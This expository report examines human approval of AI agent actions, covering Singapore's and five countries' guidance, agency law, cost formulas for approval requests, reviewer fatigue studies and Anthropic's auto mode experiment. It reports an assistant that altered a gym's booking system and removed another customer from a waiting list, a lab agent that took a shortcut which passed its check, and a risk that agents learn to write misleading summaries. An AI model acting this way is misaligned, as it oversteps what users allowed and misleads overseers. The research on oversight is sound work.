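Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) has published some of the most detailed advice on approvals. In the IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), it accepts that people cannot continuously oversee every agent workflow at scale. It recommends human approval at "significant checkpoints", which can include:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or anything that may create liability
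- irreversible actions, such as payments, sent messages and permanent deletions
- unusual behaviour, such as a delivery route twice as long as the median
- cases the user has chosen, such as purchases above a certain amount

One of the IMDA's case studies is CodeBuddy, a programming agent from the Chinese company Tencent. By default it reads files without asking, but it needs approval to edit them, run commands or contact a website. Another company, Dayos, sorted its internal IT requests by severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles 60% of the requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, an engineer must approve the agent's proposed fix. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

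The IMDA says organisations should measure reviewer fatigue. It suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change an action and how long they take, since few rejections and quick answers may be signs of rubber-stamping. These measures are easy to collect but hard to interpret, because a low rejection rate could mean that the reviewer is careless or that the orchestrator makes few mistakes. For example, if only one of the conference's 15 irreversible actions is wrong, a perfect reviewer rejects 7% of them. The IMDA also recommends keeping approval requests short and clear about the risk, requiring a written justification for high-risk approvals, and blocking the action when the approver cannot be reached.

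Security agencies from Australia, the US, the UK, Canada and New Zealand give similar advice in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). They want people to approve high-impact actions beforehand, and designers or operators, rather than the agent, to decide which actions need that approval. They suggest that several agents jointly approve actions with moderate stakes. If the stakes are high, a person must also approve.

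The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) later linked this advice to a case that ABC News reported in August. A user had asked an AI assistant to book gym classes. The assistant altered the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed, and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved this, and the assistant could not undo it. A rule requiring approval only for payments would not have applied, because removing someone from a list involves no payment.

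Ashurst's *DRCF* reports that Britain's regulators for competition, finance, data protection and communications all consider existing law applicable to AI agents. Reed Smith's *Regulators turn their attention to agentic AI* reports that the competition regulator expects businesses that use agents with consumers to have people regularly review the agents' performance. Such reviews take place after the agents have acted and don't require a person to approve each action.

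Financial authorities differ in emphasis. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board consider overall accountability more important than a human in the loop. In October, an international financial watchdog called for clear, risk-based triggers for when agents must seek human approval (*Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, The Express Tribune, 2026). These positions are compatible, since a firm can remain accountable for everything its agents do while a person approves only some of it.

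### Who answers for a subagent

The law already has rules for human agents who pass work to someone else. An agent acts on behalf of another person, the principal, who has agreed to this and can direct the work. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), the American Law Institute's summary of US common law, an agent may appoint a subagent only with actual or apparent authority. Actual authority comes from the principal's permission, which can be implied. For example, someone who hires an agent to ship goods through several ports would expect the agent to use local agents. Apparent authority exists when the principal has given outsiders good reason to believe that the agent has permission.

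An agent who appoints a subagent is responsible to the principal for what the subagent does, and the subagent's dealings with outsiders may also bind the principal. If the agent instead recruits someone to work directly for the principal, that person is a fellow agent, and the recruiter does not take on the same responsibility.

In the conference example, the company would be the principal, the orchestrator would be its agent, and the venue subagent would also be a subagent in the legal sense. The company has probably given permission by choosing a product known to create subagents. Permission is less clear if the orchestrator passes the hotel search and the guest list to an agent run by another company.

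In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), Noam Kolt, a legal scholar, uses agency law to identify familiar problems with AI agents: the agent has information the principal lacks, has discretion, and may not be loyal. Kolt doubts that the usual remedies, such as incentives, monitoring and enforcement, will work well on systems that operate at great speed and scale and make decisions nobody can interpret.

The analogy fails most clearly on responsibility. The Restatement treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, not as agents. An orchestrator cannot consent to act for anyone, owns nothing and cannot pay damages. The rule on subagents gives the principal a responsible person to turn to, but an orchestrator cannot be that person. If the venue subagent books the wrong hall, the company can only seek compensation from the vendor, and its claim will depend on their contract and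 product liability law.

A company also cannot shift the blame to its software. Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares, and the airline suggested to a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024, the tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to compensate the passenger.

A missing approval doesn't necessarily void a contract either. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, software can form a contract without anyone reviewing its actions or the terms. A US company could therefore owe the hall's cancellation fee even if nobody at the company had read the clause.

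The requirement to get permission before delegating carries over better, as a rule for engineers. The IMDA recommends that an agent's authority be non-transferable by default and never exceed that of the user who grants it. The five countries' security agencies want developers to prevent agents from delegating without approval unless the delegation has an expiry time and a record of who granted what to whom.

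### What the conference user has to do

For a company in the EU, the rules would apply to the conference as follows.

| Rule or guidance | Status in December 2026 | What it means for the conference |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Not yet in application, and limited to high-risk systems | No duty, unless the company uses the orchestrator to evaluate staff, for example |
| AI Act, duty on AI literacy | Binding | The company must take measures to help staff who use the orchestrator understand it |
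| GDPR, Article 22 | Binding | A person must really decide anything that significantly affects a colleague, unless an exception applies |
| Contract law | Binding | The company may have to honour bookings that nobody reviewed |
| Singapore's framework | Advice | The user approves payments, messages and contract terms |
| Five countries' security guidance | Advice | The user approves high-impact actions, and the company decides beforehand which those are |

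The advice covers roughly the 15 actions that nobody can undo. The company is free to ignore it, but a court deciding whether the company took reasonable care might consider the advice.

The five countries' agencies recommend using AI agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which would be awkward here because two guests use wheelchairs, and that is sensitive health information. A cautious company might keep it out of the system, but then the venue subagent might choose a hall with stairs. The company could instead ask for step-free access without giving names or reasons, which would reveal little about anyone.

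## Working out what constant approval costs

Official advice would have the conference user approve about 15 actions, but a cautious company could still demand approval of all 300. The usual objection is that this defeats the purpose of delegating:

1. People delegate to an orchestrator to save their attention.
2. Constant approval returns each decision to them.
3. The burden grows with the number of agents.
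4. Constant approval therefore removes much of the benefit of delegating.

The first and third premises are empirical, because they depend on why people use orchestrators and how requests reach them. The second is almost true by definition, but it exaggerates. Each request hands the user only a yes-or-no decision on one proposal, while the agents still find the halls, compare the prices and write the emails. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) says that an agent that always escalates never reduces the human workload. That is true in its experiments, where the whole task is one yes-or-no prediction, such as whether a lender will approve a loan. But a user who approves 300 steps in planning a conference still avoids work such as searching for a caterer.

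The first premise is too narrow, because people also delegate for speed and skill. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article published by Anthropic, describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who started an agent at 10 p.m. The agent ran until 5 a.m. and produced three code changes. Under constant approval, it would have stopped at its first approval request and waited for the engineer to wake up.

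When a subagent has a skill the user lacks, constant approval doesn't remove the benefit of that skill. Suppose the hall's contract is in Portuguese, which the user can't read. The venue subagent's ability to read it is just as useful however many approvals the user gives. But the approvals are less useful, because the user can't judge what they are accepting.

### How long 300 approvals take

At 20 seconds each, 300 approvals take 100 minutes, and the user spends 80 of those minutes approving requests to read something. That is annoying, but it doesn't defeat the purpose of delegating. If organising the conference by hand takes three working days, or 24 hours, the user still saves more than 22 hours.

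The user and the agents lose more time because of when the requests arrive. If the user is doing other work and needs an extra minute to return to it after each request, the interruptions add five hours. The user could avoid them by only watching the screen, but would then lose the time between requests. The orchestrator and its six subagents would make about 43 requests each, so if the user takes ten minutes to answer on average, each agent spends about seven hours waiting. These response times are invented, but with almost any realistic figures, clicking takes the least time.

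Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, measured part of this trade-off. They first watched eight people use commercial agents for tasks such as booking travel. One participant said they would rather do the task themselves than check every step. But seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end, when they had to search the whole record for the first mistake.

The researchers then built a model that schedules checks to minimise total time. This includes the time to check the work so far and, if it contains an error, to find the first one and redo everything after it. They tested the schedule with 48 people who supervised simulated agents in shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Compared with a single check at the end, the schedule cut the average time per task from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.5%, and 81% of participants preferred it. Most of the saving came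 from tasks where the error occurred early, and the extra checks slightly slowed tasks where it occurred late.

The participants did not test approval of every step, but a simulation by Zhou, Roy and colleagues shows that it can be the right policy for an unreliable agent. In a 16-step task, the best schedule has a check at nearly every step if the agent gets each step right 70% of the time or less. Above 80%, the number of checks falls quickly, and at 99% only the final check remains.

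However, this model includes only time, and assumes that the user notices every error and the agent can redo the work. An agent that is 99% reliable per step still makes at least one mistake in about 15% of 16-step tasks (1 − 0.99¹⁶ ≈ 0.15). That rate is acceptable if the agent adds the wrong item to a shopping cart, but not if it pays a deposit the company can't recover.

### How the burden grows with more agents

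*OrchVis* (Zhou, 2025), a proposal for displaying the work of several agents, cites a finding that a person's effort grows at least in proportion to the number of groups they direct, which supports the third premise. The original source, *Human Interaction with Robot Swarms* (Kolling, Walker and colleagues, 2015), is more conditional. It classifies tasks rather than measuring effort, and in one of its three cases effort doesn't grow at all. The classification uses notation from computer science, where O(n) means that work grows in proportion to n.

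| How the robots or agents work | Operator's effort for n of them | Example with robots | In the conference example |
|---|---|---|---|
| They coordinate themselves | O(1): does not grow | Marking an area on a map for them to search | Approving one plan for the whole event |
| They work independently, and each needs the same attention | O(n): grows in proportion | Authorising each weapons release in turn | Approving each subagent's bookings separately |
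| They depend on each other, and the operator coordinates them | More than O(n): grows faster | Getting several robots to push one box | Making the trains, hotel nights and programme fit together by hand |

In the last case, the number of possible conflicts grows quickly because any subagent's work may conflict with any other's. Six subagents form 15 pairs, and 12 form 66. An orchestrator is useful largely because it resolves these conflicts itself, so the user's effort need not grow with the number of subagents. Under constant approval, that effort does grow, because each additional subagent adds its own requests.

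The total approval time depends on the number of actions, so if 12 subagents shared the same 300 actions, the user would still spend 100 minutes clicking. But the requests would come faster and from more unrelated jobs. Suppose each agent works for 100 seconds and then asks for an approval that takes the user 20 seconds. One person can keep up with six such agents, because (100 + 20) / 20 = 6. The conference has seven, so the user would click without a break while at least one agent waited. Reid and colleagues call this overload "oversight saturation" and warn that it can set in unnoticed long before anything fails.

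In management research, a manager's span of control is the number of people they can direct effectively. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) apply the idea to AI in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, asking how many agents an expert can oversee without excessive fatigue and with an acceptably low error rate. The answer depends on the task and on how much reliability matters compared with cost.

Figures for how many drones or robots one person can supervise vary widely. *GURU* (2026) reports that US rules allow one person to fly only one small drone at a time without a waiver. In *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025), operators believed they could manage about seven drones each, though their actual limit may differ. *GURU* also describes field studies by the US defence research agency DARPA in which one person supervised 100 robots. The operator's workload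 repeatedly crossed the threshold for overload, even though the programme was designed around robots with considerable autonomy.

The law does not account for this limit. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that agents can act faster and more often than the person legally responsible for them can supervise, and that the problem becomes acute when one person is responsible for many agents.

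### When a request is worth making

Whether a particular request is worth the user's time depends on four quantities:

- c, the cost of reviewing the request
- p, the chance that the proposed action is harmful
- d, the reviewer's detection rate
- L, the avoidable loss, meaning the loss that a refusal would prevent

Without a request, the expected loss is p × L. With one, the reviewer stops a share d of the harmful actions, so the expected loss falls to (1 − d) × p × L, but the company also pays c. Asking is therefore worthwhile if c + (1 − d) × p × L is less than p × L, which simplifies to:

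p × d × L > c

If the user's time is worth $60 an hour, a 20-second approval request costs $0.33. Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful. If the user catches 90% of harmful actions, the request is worth its cost when the avoidable loss from a harmful action is more than about $370. If the user catches only 13.6%, the loss has to exceed about $2,450. The 13.6% figure comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which reports how often paid testers stopped a dangerous command during a programming task.

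The next table applies the formula to four actions in the conference example, with invented probabilities and losses. A request is worth making if the expected saving exceeds $0.33.

| Action | p | L | Saving at d = 90% | Saving at d = 13.6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a hall's web page | 1 in 1,000 | $1 | Under $0.01 | Under $0.01 |
| Reserve hotel rooms with free cancellation | 1 in 100 | $20 | $0.18 | $0.03 |
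| Send the invitations | 1 in 100 | $200 | $1.80 | $0.27 |
| Pay the deposit on the hall | 1 in 100 | $3,000 | $27.00 | $4.08 |

The user should review the deposit at either detection rate, but not the web page or the rooms. Whether they should review the invitations depends on how carefully they read. The table also suggests that 20 seconds is too short for the deposit, because at $60 an hour, a 90% chance of catching a mistake in it is worth up to 27 minutes of the user's time.

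Other researchers have derived similar rules. *Act or Escalate?* assumes a perfect reviewer, so d is 1. Under its rule, if a mistake costs four times as much as a review, the agent should escalate whenever it is less than 75% sure of being right. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) includes the reviewer's reliability, but its reviewer is a more senior AI agent that takes over the task.

In practice, p is hard to estimate, and the agent's own estimate is unreliable. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models and found them overconfident in 66% of the combinations of model and test condition. A company could instead estimate p from records of past errors by type of action.

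The cost c also varies, because some requests are harder to read than others and some are pointless. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) assigns each question a cost of one unit, plus up to one unit if it is hard to read and up to one more if it was avoidable. Asking a customer to confirm their only order is avoidable, while proposing a replacement product is not, because only the customer can accept it. Limiting agents to between one and three questions per task reduced this cost by 36–73%, and the agents kept 86–94% of the score they had earned with unlimited questions. The users were simulated, and the limit did not apply to mandatory confirmations, so the result covers optional questions but not approvals of payments.

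Products with similar accuracy can also need different amounts of review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, one needed human review in 39.2% of cases and the other in 29.6%. A company choosing an orchestrator should therefore compare how much supervision each one needs, as well as how often it succeeds. Tomašev and colleagues write that monitoring critical tasks may cost so much that hiring a person is cheaper.

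### Losses to other people

The avoidable loss must include everyone's losses, or the user will require approval too rarely. If the venue subagent books a hall with stairs, the user may lose $200 in rebooking fees, while two colleagues who can't climb them may miss the conference. Even with the right total, the formula doesn't show who gains and who loses. The user saves 20 seconds by skipping an approval, while the colleagues bear the risk without compensation.

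For actions that affect other people, a favourable calculation is therefore not enough to justify skipping the check. Some of the engineers Vorwerck interviewed already treat these actions differently. The Nuro engineer lets agents work on his own code without individual approvals, but reads their comments on colleagues' code before they are posted. A manager at the health company Garner Health has set his agents' automated check not to approve messages to other people.

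### Approval as consent and as training

An approval can be worth something even if the action is harmless, because it lets people decide what an agent does in their name. In a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 22.4% of software practitioners refused to give blanket permission and preferred to decide each time. If v stands for the value of being asked, the condition becomes:

p × d × L + v > c

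Since c is only $0.33, v does not have to be large. Someone who would pay a dollar to see each message before it goes out under their name has a good reason to demand approval, even if the messages are always fine. But probably few users would place that much value on being asked whether an agent may open a train timetable.

Clicking "accept" is also weak evidence of consent if the user hasn't read the request. One participant in *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through repeated prompts without looking at them closely. Users seem more willing to say what they want when they review plans. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of requests for single actions. This may be partly because most single actions are routine.

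Approvals can also teach users what the system does and, as Mateescu's account suggests, keep them in practice. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue for similar reasons that developers should slow users down at strategic points. They also warn that repeated requests lead to approval fatigue, so their argument supports some approvals but not 300.

The value of this training probably declines with experience. A participant in the study by Zhou, Roy and colleagues compared an agent to a new employee, whose intermediate work the participant would check until trust was established. Usage data cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) are consistent with this. Experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often than others, but also interrupted the agent more often. They may have learned when to step in, or people who were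 already good at supervising agents may have been more likely to keep using the product. A company could reasonably ask for many approvals at a user's first conference and far fewer at the tenth.

### How each request can weaken the others

The formula treats each request separately. If extra requests make the user less attentive, each one also lowers the detection rate for all the others, and the formula leaves out that cost. In the table of conference actions, the expected loss from the deposit is $30 before any review. If a pointless request lowers the user's chance of catching a bad deposit by just one percentage point, it costs another $0.30, almost as much as the 20 seconds the user spends on it.

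In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated this effect with 125 actions by programming agents. A filter decided which actions to send to a reviewer, who became less reliable as the requests piled up. With a reviewer who could handle 25 requests before tiring, 57% of the dangerous actions got through when the filter sent everything, compared with 42% when it sent 64% of the actions. The best percentage to send would be much lower for the conference, because most of its actions only read information, while two-thirds of the actions in Turan's simulation were dangerous or needed approval.

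Under the same fatigue model, a user facing 300 approval requests catches every visible error in the first 25. The detection rate then falls by two percentage points with each request until it reaches 20%, so the average over all 300 is about 32%. A user who reviews only the 15 irreversible actions would catch every visible error in them. Asking only about those 15 would prevent more harm if they account for more than about a third of the avoidable loss. Constant approval would do even worse if the payments came last, when the user is most tired.

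This calculation depends on assumptions about fatigue that Turan did not test on people. Real reviewers make mistakes even when fresh, and they recover when they take a break. The calculation also leaves out errors that a payment request doesn't show, such as a poor comparison of halls.

Field data suggest that scrutiny falls with repetition. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments per review fell by 22% from the first tenth of each person's reviews to the last. Approval of code written by people did not rise over the same period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general. But Yu and colleagues did not directly measure the quality of the agents' code. If it improved,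 approving more of it with fewer comments could be reasonable.

### What happened when Anthropic replaced most approvals

The largest real-world comparison comes from Claude Code. In August 2026, Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default. In this mode, an automated check reviews actions that users would otherwise have to approve. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. Anthropic reports that, among business-plan customers who adopted auto mode, users submit about 25% more pull requests (sets of code changes sent for review).

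The first figure shows that users were interrupted less, as expected after most requests were removed, but it doesn't show that they got more done. The second figure is closer to a measure of benefit, but the users chose auto mode themselves. The Decoder, reporting on an earlier Anthropic study, notes that new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so more often. People who adopt auto mode may therefore be more experienced and might have submitted more code anyway. Their work may also suit long, uninterrupted runs. A fair test would assign users to each setting at random.

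Anthropic is also measuring its own product, and it has a commercial interest in people using it for longer. More pull requests do not necessarily mean more useful software, since somebody still has to review them and some may be poor.

Even if auto mode caused the whole increase, approvals would have reduced output by one-fifth (1 − 1/1.25 = 0.2), which does not show that they removed most of the benefit of delegating. True constant approval would probably reduce output further, because the previous default was less strict. It let Claude Code read files without asking, and by June 2026 almost half of its command-line users had written rules that let some commands through automatically. Anthropic also suspects that many users approved requests by reflex. Reading each request properly would have taken them longer.

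## Judging whether approvals catch errors

The calculation of what an approval is worth used two detection rates, 90% and 13.6%. The 90% was an assumption about a careful user. The 13.6% comes from an experiment Anthropic published in August 2026, when it announced that Claude Code would stop asking for most approvals by default. If the lower figure is typical, a user who approves all 300 conference actions takes on the blame for mistakes but gets little protection from them.

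### A dangerous command among routine requests

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do programming work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about approvals. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Accepting it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed. The vendor recorded whether the tester accepted.

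Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Auto mode's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that a tester had accepted, while testers refused six that the check would have allowed. Testers and the check both stopped the same 137 commands.

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
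| Tester accepted | 800 | 110 |

Using both the check and a human reviewer would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the check alone. Testers did worse on the commands that the check missed, refusing only 5% of them compared with 15% of those it blocked. Perhaps the commands that got past the check also looked less alarming to people.

Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the check's rate stayed flat. A conference user who has to approve every action would reach the 50th request one-sixth of the way through. If the request for the hall deposit came after that, and the user's detection rate had dropped to 5%, the request would save $1.50 of the $30 expected loss from the earlier example. That is still more than the $0.33 cost of the user's time, but the company would keep 95%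 of the risk.

### How far the result carries

With 1,053 testers, the margin of error is about two percentage points either way, so chance explains little of the result. It is less clear how well the test matches real work. The testers had no code or data of their own to lose, so they had less reason to stop a dangerous command than someone whose own files would be deleted. But they also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual, and the command was clearly dangerous, which made it much easier to spot than an error like a misread cancellation clause.

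Because each tester met only one dangerous command, the experiment can't show whether people become more alert after a mistake, and the fall from 17% to 5% compares different testers at different points. If people who click quickly were more likely to reach the 50th request, part of the fall is due to who remained rather than to fatigue.

A detection rate is also incomplete without the rate of false alarms, because someone who refused every request would stop every dangerous command but get no work done. A fair comparison between the testers and the check should include how often each refused something harmless.

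Anthropic sells Claude Code and used the experiment to justify a change to it. It also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. However, an AI model graded the sessions, and users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, which would make little sense if people always caught only 13.6% of dangerous actions.

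### What a 97% approval rate shows

According to Anthropic, Claude Code users accept 97% of permission requests. This figure doesn't show whether they read the requests properly, and neither do the rejection rates that the IMDA suggests tracking. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and users also refuse 3% of the harmless ones, for instance because they have changed their minds. Because harmful requests are so rare, a user who catches 90% of them would accept 96.9% of all requests, while one who catches 13.6% would accept 97.0%.

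How people avoid the requests is more telling. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests. About 62% of users have used that mode or have told the program not to ask again about a shell command (a text instruction to the computer). Many standing permissions are also broader than they look. Anthropic reports that 5% of active command-line users allow any shell command and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python. Since a Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere, the second permission is nearly as broad as the first.

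These users aren't necessarily careless. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 82.2% of practitioners said they were more willing to grant permission in an isolated environment, where a mistake can do less damage. But others just want the interruptions to stop. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of damage to files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval. People rarely report sessions that go well, so these numbers don't measure how risky automatic approval is, but they do show that a policy of constant approval can fail because users turn it off.

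In 31 of the reports, the request did not show what the user needed to know, and some reports involved both problems. A request to run a Python file called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the file to run. Reading the request more carefully would not have made the user much safer, because it showed the command but not its effect on the files.

### Better results with plainer requests

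An independent experiment found a far higher detection rate. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) asked 34 people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and banking. They had to accept or refuse each of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks they had assigned, and seven went beyond those tasks, for example by reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

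The participants refused the seven unrequested actions 59.6% of the time. They accepted the necessary ones 94.1% of the time, so they weren't refusing everything. The average refusal rate was lowered by one action that many people would consider helpful, calling the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 participants allowed. They refused the other six unrequested actions 68% of the time.

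Several differences could explain the gap between this result and Anthropic's. Yan described each action in plain language and included the data, recipient or amount. More than a third of the actions were unrequested, so participants were often reminded that something could be wrong. Supervising was their only task, and they took only 142 seconds on average to make all 18 decisions. Anthropic's testers had programming to do and saw a single bad request among many good ones, though neither group had anything real at stake.

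If a conference user decided only the 15 irreversible actions, the number of requests would be closer to what Yan's participants saw, and the wording could be closer too. But most of those 15 actions would be fine, so the user would see fewer faulty requests that remind them to stay alert.

In Yan's study, removing routine requests did not by itself improve people's judgement of the rest. For another group of 44 people, an AI model let eight harmless actions through and asked about the other ten, which included all seven that the user had not requested. This group refused 53.9% of those seven, slightly less than the people who saw all 18 requests. The difference may be chance, and two minutes of clicking probably doesn't tire anyone much, so there was little fatigue for fewer requests to relieve.

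Participants said they felt in control under every design Yan tested, including one that let clearly more unrequested actions through. A company therefore can't rely on users' sense of control to judge whether its approvals work.

### Errors that don't look like errors

In both experiments, the bad action was visible in the request. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether people also catch hidden errors. Their 36 participants completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced correct code, sometimes code that visibly failed, and sometimes code with a hidden defect that passed the automatic tests. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects, and they remained highly confident about their work.

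Many of them had been checking, but some ran general checks that could not have exposed the defect, and others saw evidence of it and misread it. In earlier interviews with 12 regular users of AI, one described long exchanges in which they mostly typed "yes", "no" or a request to fix something. The measures of reviewer fatigue that Singapore's IMDA suggests are limited because a reviewer who takes ten minutes over a request may spend that time on the wrong check.

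Supervision worked better in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), a study of websites that try to manipulate their visitors, for example with pre-ticked boxes. Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and eight while supervising a recording of Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent. Supervised tasks went better than solo ones for ten of the 16 manipulative designs, equally well for four and worse for two. With pre-ticked boxes, the success rate rose from 33% to 80%. Participants often stopped the agent as soon as it did something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them. They almost always looked closely when it asked for confirmation at an important moment, such as before an order.

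Some of this gain came from the agent, since the researchers had chosen Operator for its skill at avoiding such tricks. People also saw less when supervising. They reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of supervised tasks, compared with 59% of the tasks they did alone, and one said they had seen only the product the agent clicked. With only 22 participants, that difference could be due to chance, but it suggests that a conference organizer asked to approve one hall may judge it sensibly without considering the others.

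### Why attention falls

Most explanations for careless approval predate AI agents. Through habituation, people respond less to something that keeps recurring, such as a security warning that has never mattered. Automation bias, or relying too much on a system's output, can add to this effect. People who only watch a process also tend to lose situation awareness, their grasp of what is going on. A user who has answered 200 requests from seven agents may have seen every hotel price without realising that the travel subagent is still using the old date.

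Lisanne Bainbridge described a slower problem in 1983 and called it an irony of automation. As a system takes over more routine work, its operator gets less practice and knows less about what the system is doing. But the operator still has to step in when something unusual happens, which is when practice and knowledge matter most. A more reliable system makes the problem worse because the operator steps in less often.

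In a position paper, Mitchell and colleagues apply this research to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue from existing studies and do not report a new experiment. Some parts of their claim are much better supported than others.

| Effect | Measured or reported with AI agents | Inferred from other technology |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Testers refused fewer dangerous commands late in a session; code reviewers approved more with experience | People pay less attention to repeated security warnings |
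| Automation bias | Confident programmers missed hidden defects | People accept wrong suggestions from other automated systems |
| Loss of situation awareness | Supervisors of a web agent reported noticing slightly fewer manipulative designs | Operators who only monitor a system are worse at taking over |
| Loss of skill | Some users say their programming skills are getting rusty | People who write essays with a chatbot show weaker brain connectivity in early studies |

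Habituation has the best evidence, some of it from users themselves. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 33.6% of 107 practitioners said they had become less careful with requests over time, and 20.6% approved by default. Nearly half said they read requests carefully, and 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. Yet Anthropic's testers stopped only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. The two groups were different, which may explain some of the gap, but people may also overestimate how careful they are.

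Yu and colleagues tried to separate habituation from justified trust in a study of code reviewers. If reviewers approved more code because the agents had improved, approvals should have risen with the calendar date, even among people who had done few reviews. Instead, approval depended mainly on how many reviews a person had already done and hardly at all on the date. The test isn't decisive, because each person's experience grows as time passes, and half of the reviewers had done no more than 17 reviews. Between the earlier and later halves of their reviews, 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less so, and the rest did not change.

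The median time between an agent's submission and the review also rose, from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Yu and colleagues suspect that the extra time was spent waiting in a queue, since the reviewers also wrote fewer comments. Someone who measured only the delay could easily have mistaken it for more thorough reviewing.

The claim about lost skill is much weaker. Yu and colleagues followed reviewers for up to seven months, but they measured approvals and comments, not ability. Most of the research that Mitchell and colleagues cite on skill concerns people who use AI to do their work, whether or not they supervise it. If a conference organiser forgets how to read a contract, it is probably because the venue subagent now reads the contracts. Approving the subagent's payments didn't cause the loss, and removing the approvals would not reverse it. This evidence better fits the claim that delegation degrades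 the overseer.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines and autocomplete. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan that is still unfolding. They add that agents are changing too quickly for people's habits to keep up. This reply is plausible, but experience may also teach people when to interrupt an agent, as usage data on Claude Code suggest.

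Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, agents may learn to write confident summaries that leave out awkward details, even if nobody intends this. They have not measured this risk, but it gives developers a reason not to treat a click on "accept" as proof that the action was right.

### Right answers by the wrong method

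*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) reports fieldwork for the research institute Data & Society in a laboratory that tests AI agents on biological data. In one test, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It was supposed to calculate averages for each fly and then combine them, but it used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to average speed, so the result fell within the permitted range and the agent initially passed. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer.

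Approving the final result would not have caught this, and approving each step might not have either, because a request to run a calculation on a file of fly movements looks the same whether the calculation covers one fly or all of them. Approvals could miss a similar error in planning the conference. If the venue subagent compares three halls in detail and guesses the prices of the rest, it may still recommend a good hall within budget. The user would have no reason to refuse the deposit, but the same shortcut could lead to a bad choice next time.

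Another error in the laboratory came from a difference between two programming languages used for data analysis. Python numbers the items in a list from zero, while MATLAB starts from one. An agent that moved data between them without correcting for this would put every label one video frame away from where it belonged, but the program would still run and the graph would look plausible.

Passi and Singh argue that people can intervene effectively only if they know what the system can do, can see what it is doing and have real control over it. In the products they observed, developers paid most attention to letting users intervene and least to helping them understand and observe the system. They think this is partly because a confirmation button is easier to build than a usable account of the agent's work.

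Showing users everything would not solve this. Passi and Singh describe a system of five agents that was asked a trivia question about which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, which would take a person half an hour to read at 240 words a minute.

One researcher in the laboratory used a simpler check. When a fly walks, its left and right front legs move in alternation, so he plotted the movement of both and checked whether the lines alternated too. If they didn't, something had gone wrong earlier in the analysis. The plot took seconds to read, but he needed to know how flies walk to think of it, and it would not have revealed labels that were off by a single frame. Passi and Singh studied one laboratory and didn't measure how often such checks succeed. Their cases suggest that even experts who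 are good reviewers can get little from a standard approval request, because the useful evidence is specific to the task and a general-purpose button doesn't display it.

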